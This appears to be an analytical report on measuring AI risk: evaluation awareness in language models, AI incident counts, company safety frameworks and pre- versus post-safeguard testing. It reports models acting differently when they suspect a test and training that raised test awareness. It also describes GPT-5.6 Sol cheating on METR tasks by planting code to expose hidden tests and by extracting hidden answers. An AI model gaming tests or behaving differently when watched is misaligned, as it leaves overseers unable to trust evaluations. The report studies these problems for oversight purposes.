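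On 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the explanations indicated awareness of being tested. They did so 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, though Claude never said there that it suspected a test. The figure was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

Anthropic warns that the explanations can be wrong and sometimes include invented details about the conversation. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the method does not find awareness everywhere. But the real conversations involved different tasks from the tests, so some of the difference in rates may come from subject or style. The two test figures are also not Evaluation Differentials, because nobody measured whether Claude programmed better or took fewer destructive actions when the explanations indicated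 awareness.

A model's internal signs of recognizing a test can differ from what it writes on a given prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models and found in each an internal signal that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. They then scored what the models wrote, from 0 for no sign of awareness to 3 for a strategic response to the test. The correlation between the internal signal and this score never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than for a random signal.

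The correlation is low partly because at least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0, which left little variation to predict. The internal signal was still related to what the models wrote. When Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened it in four of the models, stated awareness generally rose, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

### Correlations between awareness and safe behaviour

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for distinguishing between a model recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Only acting on it creates a gap between test results and behaviour in ordinary use. The simplest way to look for this is to compare test runs in which the model mentioned the test with runs in which it did not.

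Alt made this comparison for the robot tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. If this suspicion caused the difference, simulated tests would underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use.

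Alt nevertheless concludes that test awareness does not appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse. It then guessed that it was supposed to carry out the instruction, and did so, mixing two chemicals that produce a toxic gas.

The 15-point gap could also arise if awareness was more common in the type of episode where unsafe actions were rarer. Across the models with visible reasoning, signs of awareness appeared in 19% of episodes where the model answered in a single turn and 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step. Across all six models, unsafe actions occurred in 21% of single-turn episodes and 43% of step-by-step ones. If these rates applied to one model with two single-turn episodes for every step-by-step one, and awareness had no effect, the unsafe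 rate would still be 24% with awareness and 29% without. These averages cannot show how much of the gap for DeepSeek's model arose this way, but because some of it could have, the gap alone is weak evidence of an effect.

The measure of awareness is also limited because Alt could read the full reasoning of only the three open-weight models. Claude Fable 5.2 returned summaries of its reasoning, and the two GPT models usually returned nothing, so the results provide little evidence about awareness in the closed-weight models.

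A correlation can also hide differences between kinds of evaluation awareness. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests and sorted the runs by what the model wrote about being tested.

| What the model wrote in its reasoning | Runs | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
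| The user is testing its abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its limits | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| It is in a test of unspecified purpose | 1,103 | 77.2% |

The model refused far more often when it believed the user was testing its limits than when it believed the user was testing its abilities. A single figure for test awareness would combine these two beliefs and hide the difference. If that figure fell by half, the effect on the refusal rate would depend on which belief had become less common.

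The refusal rate across all these runs was 44.7%, ten points higher than in the runs without stated awareness. Awareness may not explain the whole difference, because the requests that make a model suspect a test may also be the ones it would refuse anyway. When Zhuang and Aranguri gave each request equal weight, the gap between runs about limits and runs without awareness shrank from 45 points to 35. They also chose the 55 requests that produced the most awareness, so the ten-point figure probably overstates the gap for a typical set of requests.

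### Experiments that change awareness

To find out whether awareness of being tested causes safer behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness and hold the rest of the situation constant. Zhuang and Aranguri did this for 52 of the requests. For each one they took a run without stated awareness, replaced a sentence in the model's reasoning with a short statement about being tested, and let the model continue from there 50 times. They tried 11 such statements and compared each with the neutral "The user is testing me."

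Ten of the 11 statements changed the refusal rate in the predicted direction. Statements about abilities generally led to fewer refusals, while statements about limits led to more. Refusal rates differed by 21.9 points in the main comparison, which was between a statement about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. A second open-weight model showed a similar pattern.

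This experiment is much better evidence of cause than the table above, but it only compares two kinds of awareness. The neutral statement also mentioned a test, so the experiment does not show how much either kind changes behaviour from ordinary use. Zhuang and Aranguri also tried to remove awareness by restarting runs from just before the sentence that expressed it. In 66% of the continuations, the model soon expressed the same kind of awareness again, so they could not isolate the effect of removing it.

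OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained models not to scheme. The models' covert actions became rarer in tests, but their awareness of being tested also rose. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert actions became more common when the experimenters suppressed the models' reasoning about the test, and less common when they introduced it. Because the experimenters changed the awareness themselves, the result is evidence that awareness caused part of the measured improvement.

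To judge the training, it matters how much of the improvement depends on the model's awareness of being tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training cut covert actions from 10% to 1% in the standard test, but only from 10% to 4% with awareness suppressed. A third of the nine-point improvement would then depend on awareness. Even the 4% would not be the rate in ordinary use, because a test with awareness suppressed still differs from real work in many other ways.

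Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests each, in an original version and with several kinds of added context. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the reply, as one would expect if models behave better under test. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when they were told that the situation was real.

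If these two versions stand in for a test and ordinary use, the average difference in harmful compliance is only +1 point, in the opposite direction from the usual worry, possibly because any warning that a reply matters makes models more careful. However, a sentence claiming that a situation is real is a poor substitute for real use, and most of the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The averages also hide large effects on individual models. Some became up to 44 points less compliant with one of these two wordings, and describing a request as hypothetical made one model 30 points more compliant.

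Detecting these effects depended heavily on the scoring method. Each of the 35 models had four altered versions to compare with the original, which made 140 comparisons. Of these, 21 showed statistically significant differences when scored by an AI judge, but only one did when scored by a simple keyword search.

The measured difference in behavior can also depend on whether one counts refusals or harmful answers. In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of prompts that described the same task as real or as hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one, but compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. Most of the missing refusals had become ambiguous replies.

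### When testers cannot interpret their own results

Apollo Research received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no severe misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model often stated that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken considerable time. It therefore declined to give a formal assessment. In the system card, Apollo and Anthropic agreed that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

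The UK AI Security Institute took a different approach with the same model. It spent three working days looking for attempts to sabotage AI safety research, found none, and published that result with the caution that the model might behave differently when given a real opportunity. The Institute recorded stated awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, whereas Apollo reported high levels, so the amount of awareness a tester sees probably depends on the test as well as the model. The Institute's result supports the claim that the model did not sabotage research in those tests, but showing that it would rarely do so in real work would require evidence from conditions much closer to that work.

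## What incident counts can and cannot show

Incident counts come from real use, which avoids the main problem with tests, but they also vary with exposure and reporting.

Suppose the makers of an AI assistant halve the harm it does per use. Over the same year, use quadruples and the share of harms reported rises by half:

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 5 | × 0.5 |
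| Uses (millions) | 100 | 400 | × 4 |
| All harms | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
| Share reported | 20% | 30% | × 1.5 |
| Reported incidents | 200 | 600 | × 3 |

Suppose use of an AI assistant quadruples while the risk per use halves. Twice as many people are harmed, and if the share of incidents that get reported also rises by half, reported incidents triple. The lower risk per use matters to someone deciding whether to use the assistant, but the increase in harm matters more to a regulator concerned with the total.

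Dividing reports by use gives 2 per million in year one and 1.5 in year two, a fall of 25%. The true fall is 50%, so correcting for use alone gets the direction right in this case but misses half of the improvement.

### Correcting for delay, use and attention

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct counts from the AI Incident Database with methods that health agencies use to track epidemics from incomplete data. They applied up to three corrections to counts of incidents involving self-driving vehicles and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI.

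The first correction was for reporting delay. The latest months in a database show fewer incidents partly because some reports have not yet arrived. The researchers measured the usual gap between an incident and its reports, then scaled up the recent counts. For example, if a database normally has only 20% of a month's incidents by the end of that month, three recorded incidents become 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15. The average gap was 170 days for self-driving incidents, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. This correction cannot account for harms that nobody ever reports.

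The second correction was for exposure. For self-driving vehicles, Abraham and colleagues divided incidents by the miles driven autonomously in California. Nobody counts how often people make deepfakes, so they used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like or want to find again. The researchers added up the stars of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date.

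The third correction, for media attention, applied only to deepfakes. Because publicity alone can raise a count, the researchers included Google searches for "deepfake" in their estimate of how many incidents to expect:

**expected incidents = exposure × e^(constant + time trend + 0.633 × search interest)**

An increase in search interest of one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, multiplies the expected incident count by e^0.633, or 1.88. This estimate is uncertain (p = 0.121). Correcting for search interest could also remove real harm from the figures, because people may search for deepfakes more when deepfakes do more damage.

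Abraham and colleagues correct each month's count by taking the logarithm of the ratio of recorded to expected incidents, which they call excess risk. The expected count includes a time trend, so excess risk measures how far a month departs from that trend. It doesn't measure how dangerous deepfakes are, and it could stay the same while harm steadily increased.

### Self-driving incidents and official collision reports

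Self-driving vehicles offer a rare chance to check an incident count based on press reports. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the incidents in the database from January 2019 to February 2025.

The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion. The press-based count therefore accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in collisions (0.123 squared). Slow reporting does not explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was still not statistically significant.

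The researchers also sorted the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated", which governments could link to different responses. They did this once with each set of data. The two agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the greatest possible improvement on chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

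A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An official who set policy by the press-based phases would therefore have done little better than one who drew them at random. (The paper counts 85 months in this comparison, although the dates it gives span 74.)

The two sources disagree partly because they cover different events. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state's count reached 22 collisions, many of which may have been too minor to make the news. The database also included incidents outside California and some involving Tesla's driver assistance, which a human must supervise. So the low correlation is good evidence that the database count is a poor substitute for California's collision count, but weaker evidence that journalists miss the most serious crashes.

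A press count can mislead badly, as it did for Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another car had struck her, and the company suspended its operations. Its collisions in the official data dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none because its cars were off the road. In the press-based data, risk appeared to rise slightly because coverage increased. Neither change is evidence about how safely the cars drove.

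Mandatory reports also depend on the honesty of the company that files them. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the October crash by pausing a video before it showed the dragging.

### Incidents per mile

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 self-driving incidents, and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. That is 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while the rate per million miles fell by an average of 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing danger.

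The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, chance would have produced a trend at least this steep about 27% of the time. A decline of 0.023 a month adds up to about 1.1 over four years. That would be a large improvement on an average of 1.67, but 39 incidents are too few to establish that the decline was real.

The study's mileage total also appears to leave out much of the commercial driving. It comes from reports on test vehicles. Companies do not have to file these reports for vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The California State Assembly puts the distance driven by Waymo, the main robotaxi company in the state, at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and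 the third quarter of 2025. Including the missing miles would lower the incident rate in the later years, so the true fall may have been steeper than the one reported.

Weighting incidents by severity did not solve the problem either. Abraham and colleagues gave each incident between 1 and 50 points, based on a rating already in the data. The weighted total rose slightly over the decade, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The rating was also unsuitable. It had been designed to describe effects on national security, and no incident received the top grade, not even the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 or the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

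The researchers' preferred solution is to have experts interpret the figures. To demonstrate this, they read the incident reports and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. These dates plausibly mark changes in the amount of self-driving. But the method assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so it cannot test whether the cars became safer. The researchers also had the official data, and a fair trial would use experts who had not seen it.

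### Deepfakes and 22 governance events

There is no official count of deepfake incidents to compare with the database. Abraham and colleagues found 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, with 0.2 to 0.3 a month until early 2022 and an average of 6.5 a month after that. They concluded that deepfake risk moved to a permanently higher level in March 2022.

The increase is clear, but its date depends on the method's settings. Dividing the period more finely moved the main jump from March 2022 to January 2023. The paper links the March 2022 date to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but elsewhere attributes a 2023 surge to Roop.

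The name of the current phase also depends on the method. The six-phase scheme classifies the months since March 2022 as "endemic mitigated", while a simpler scheme applied to the same data classifies them as "endemic unmitigated". The researchers chose the second label because they had no evidence that any measure had reduced the risk, but a government that wanted to report good news could cite the first.

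They then compared excess risk before and after 22 governance events, including laws, international declarations and platform policies. They used three months on either side for single events and six months for groups of events. The table gives the main results in standard deviations, with p-values adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Event | Date | Change in excess risk | p |
|---|---|---|---|
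| Facebook's contest to build deepfake detectors | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California's deepfake laws take effect | January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| Early laws and platform bans (group) | January 2020 | +1.00 | 0.007 |
| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Technical standards and the proposed EU AI Act (group) | January 2022 | +1.12 | 0.007 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
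| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that policies on large platforms can reduce deepfake risk, while international frameworks cannot reach anonymous users who already have the software. This is a reasonable hypothesis, because a platform can remove a video but no authority can recall a program that thousands of people have copied. But the comparison does not establish it, since they describe their design as recording what changed around each event, not what caused the change.

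The TikTok result rests on very few incidents, since a rate of 0.2 to 0.3 a month implies only one or two in the six months around the policy. The fall may also have begun before the policy. In the finer version of the analysis, a low-risk period starts in July 2020, the month before TikTok's update, and the researchers attribute it to the COVID-19 pandemic.

Incident counts cannot separate the effects of events that happen close together. Facebook's contest, California's laws and Facebook's ban on deepfakes all fell within six weeks, so their before-and-after periods overlap almost completely. The ban also fits poorly with the theory about platforms, because risk rose after the group of measures it belongs to.

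Lawmakers tend to act when a problem is growing. If it keeps growing, risk will be higher after the law than before it, even if the law slowed the growth. Abraham and colleagues accept that an existing upward trend could explain the two increases around the early laws and standards. Conversely, a platform that acts at the peak of a scandal may get credit for a fall that would have happened anyway.

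The date of an event may also be a poor guide to when it could have had an effect. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its first prohibitions applied only from February 2025. A lack of improvement in the three months after August is therefore not evidence that the Act's rules do not work.

GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure as well. They reflect interest among programmers, not the number of deepfakes made or seen, and they do not cover commercial apps. Between February and September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any period in the analysis, but excess risk was close to average because the star count had also grown. The analysis does not establish whether deepfake tools had become less harmful per use. If stars grew faster than actual use, the apparent improvement would be false.

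### When the rules for reporting change

A change in reporting rules can move an official count overnight, without any change in the danger. In 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report certain crashes that happen while automated driving is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. The order also covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed under human supervision. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed several of the requirements from 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes the old and new rules:

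| Situation | Earlier rule | Rule since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor crash with automated driving | Always report | Report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something |
| Crash with driver assistance after which a vehicle needs towing | Report | Report only if the crash meets another condition, such as an air bag deployment |
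| Several companies know of the same crash | Each may have to report | One report is usually enough |
| No new crashes in a month | Report that there were none | No report |
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Report within one day | Report within five days |

Since June 2025, a crash no longer counts if another car bumps a robotaxi waiting at a red light and does $600 of damage. Suppose companies have 100 automated-driving crashes a month both before and after the change. Fifteen are minor bumps of this kind, and before the change a second company also reported ten of the 100 crashes. Monthly reports would fall from 110 to 85, or by 23%, even though the roads were just as dangerous.

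NHTSA made the change because it uses the reports to find possible defects, and duplicates had helped little and sometimes caused confusion. The new rule may improve oversight even though it makes the count less useful for measuring trends. A researcher could make a fairer comparison by counting only crashes that companies had to report under both versions of the rule, such as those involving a death, a trip to hospital or an air bag deployment.

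Even this would not give a crash rate, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far they drive.

Figures about the same reporting order can also differ because they have different purposes. To estimate the paperwork, NHTSA assumed it would receive 5,425 reports of automated-driving crashes a year. The California State Assembly gives the actual number over the 12 months to June 2026 as 927. Someone who mistook NHTSA's estimate for the previous year's count would wrongly conclude that crashes had fallen sharply.

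### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions when the technology failed or a safety driver had to take control. It has since replaced this measure. Disengagement counts are an ambiguous sign of danger because a cautious driver who takes over early produces more of them than one who waits, and a car on an empty highway needs less help than one in a crowded city. The California DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

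The reports also covered only vehicles with a testing permit. When a company moved cars from testing to commercial service, the reports no longer included their disengagements, although the cars were still on the road.

Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 ended disengagement reports. According to the California State Assembly, companies must now report system failures, total miles and immobilisations, where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. They must also report hard braking during tests on faster roads. The mileage requirement covers commercial service as well as testing, so it should fill the gap in the earlier estimate of incidents per mile.

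The first official figures on immobilisations will probably look alarming because there is no earlier count to compare them with. A rise from no official reports to several hundred could simply mean that the state had begun to count. Before the change, the DMV learned of these events only from the news and social media. San Francisco's transport authority warned in 2023 that the cases it knew of were probably a fraction of the total, since most happened late at night when few people were around to notice.

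The new measures also have weaknesses. A braking event counts only if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A company could tune its cars to brake just below that limit. This would improve the figure, but its effect on safety would depend on whether the cars still stopped in time.

Some rule changes have little effect on the count. California now requires crash reports for commercial vehicles as well as test vehicles, but companies were already reporting commercial vehicle crashes to the DMV voluntarily. The new requirement should therefore barely change the number of crashes reported, although it makes it harder for companies to stop reporting them.

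### New duties to report AI incidents

Several laws extend mandatory reporting to AI more generally. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents once the rules for those systems apply. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. As adopted in 2024, the article sets a general deadline of 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and for the most widespread harms. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

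Incident totals under the California, New York and European reporting rules will not be comparable with one another or with the AI Incident Database. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both state laws concern developers of the most advanced models, while the European duty for high-risk systems covers many ordinary products, such as medical devices and hiring software.

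Reports may well rise after these duties begin, and the rise could be good news, because companies will have to disclose incidents they previously kept to themselves. NHTSA notes that better monitoring can also raise a carmaker's count. A manufacturer whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, even if its vehicles are no more dangerous.

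The wording of a reporting duty affects how much harm it reveals. Under NHTSA's order, a company must report a crash as soon as it receives an allegation that meets the criteria, even if it has not verified the facts. A duty that begins only once a company has concluded that its AI caused the harm gives the company more room to delay or to judge in its own favour. To increase the number of reports, Abraham and colleagues recommend extending Article 73 to all types of incident and giving companies some legal protection if they volunteer information about near misses.

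A regulator can look for signs that a rise in reported incidents comes from better reporting. Deaths are harder to overlook than minor harms, so if reports of minor harms double while deaths stay level, more complete reporting is a likely explanation. If deaths double as well, the danger or the amount of use has probably increased. Shorter delays between incidents and reports, and first reports from companies that had never filed one, also suggest better reporting. These signs are less useful for harms such as fraud or privacy violations, where even a serious case can go unnoticed.

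## Company risk ratings, thresholds and changed definitions

Incident counts are of little use for judging the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. Governments and the public judge that risk largely by the ratings AI developers give their own models.

A developer describes how it reaches these ratings in a safety framework, its policy for finding, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Typically, it first chooses which dangers to track, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, and defines a threshold for each, usually a level of capability at which a model would become dangerous. It then tests its models and promises that if one crosses a threshold, it will have certain safeguards in place before continuing.

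OpenAI's framework has thresholds called High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It placed the model below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to advance AI research.

The company makes all of these choices, including where to set the threshold. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) described the first version of Anthropic's framework as a measurement model. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company infers it from test results and converts it into a safety level, which is only useful if the inference is valid. Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, and Kasirzadeh objected that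 it had not rigorously justified these numbers. A company that wanted a lower rating could argue that only a higher death toll should count as a catastrophe.

The evidence may not show whether a model near a threshold has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

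### Scores for 12 safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did the assessment for SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance (who makes decisions about risk and who checks them).

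A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it left the subject out, 50% if it covered it in moderate detail and 100% if its coverage was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed all 780 for consistency.

| Company | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
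| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median overall score was 18%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Hardly any framework included a process for finding unknown dangers. But the standard was deliberately aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean it does a third of what safety requires.

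A higher score shows that a company has put more of its risk management in writing or made firmer promises, but not that it keeps those promises or that they reduce risk. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. A company that works carefully but publishes little would score badly. A company could also score well with thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, because under the criteria companies get credit for having thresholds, whether or not they are good ones.

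Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best provision that any of the 12 companies had published on each criterion. A company at the median that copied the text but changed nothing else would triple its score without changing its risk. The text can still matter, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. But the company writes that framework, and vague commitments are harder to violate.

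Rankings also depend on what the raters count. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments. Another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to other raters using a wider range of evidence, including safety research. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

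### How a scoring rule changed a capability figure

A capability figure can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the model. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the time horizon is not how long the model can run.

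GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model planted code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
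|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. To see how the gap can be so large, suppose a model honestly solves 80% of eight-hour tasks. On 30-hour tasks, the longest in the test, it honestly solves 20% and cheats on another 50%. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate drops from 80% to 20%, so its 50% horizon is between eight and 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, it still succeeds on 70% of the longest tasks, so its horizon is longer than any task in the test and researchers can only extrapolate.

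Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success mixes ability at the task with skill at exploiting tests. Excluding it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The choice of how to count cheating also affects comparisons between companies. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

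METR considers none of the three numbers robust. The uncertainty matters because a model that can complete very long software tasks might be able to carry out AI research without people, and the danger from later models could then grow faster than safeguards improve. METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

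That conclusion is reasonable, but less independent than one based on a measurement alone would have been. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions and that readers should not treat its work as formal oversight.

### Anthropic's policy revision

Companies can also change the thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber tests. The final version, published in August 2025, left those thresholds out.

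Anthropic made a larger and more openly explained change on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions listed the safeguards a model would need at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not provide them in time.

The new version drops that commitment. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Stronger safeguards, such as security that could stop a government from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. The company also began publishing a list of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

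Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved so ambiguous that crossing one would not persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

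*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports another reason, an example of Goodhart's law. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Removing those consequences may therefore lead Anthropic to rate its models more honestly, even though it weakens the protection the ratings were supposed to trigger.

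Williams and Freund, who research AI governance, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do. They are still concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

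The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, but credited the company for saying so. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, METR's Chris Painter welcomed the risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company justifies one small step after another.

The revision also redefined the next threshold for AI research. The threshold had been the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and is now the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could replace a junior researcher without doubling the pace of progress would cross the old threshold but not the new one. Under the old policy, such a model would have required Anthropic to produce a detailed argument that it had reduced the risks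 to an acceptable level.

Anthropic had published four more versions by 8 July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The number of models over a threshold can be compared from year to year only if the same definition applies to all of them. The same is true of US crash reports from before and after the 2025 rule change.

### Results before and after safeguards

A rating also depends on whether the company tests the model before or after adding safeguards. Earlier tests measure what the model can do, while later tests measure how much of that ability a user can reach.

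Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report safety evaluations from both before and after mitigations are applied. They tested four models, all now outdated, on questions about hazardous chemistry. They then turned the questions into dangerous requests and recorded how often the models complied.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
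|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | Under 15% |

A regulator who saw only the compliance rates would treat o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro as similar. But if someone stole both models and removed the safeguards, o1 could provide much more information about hazardous chemistry. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough for the ordinary models to answer. This is a weaker test than a developer could run.

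The difference can be put in one line:

**expected harm = harm if the safeguards fail × probability that they fail**

Suppose one model would do 10 units of harm without safeguards, and its safeguards fail 1% of the time. Another would do 100 units without safeguards, but its safeguards fail only 0.1% of the time. Both have an expected harm of 0.1 units. If a thief disables the safeguards on both, the second model would do ten times as much harm as the first.

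A test of Claude Fable 5 with its safeguards on can end up measuring a different model. When Fable 5's classifiers, programs that screen requests and replies, detect a cyber task, an older model called Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. To measure Fable 5's own ability, Anthropic has to test Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

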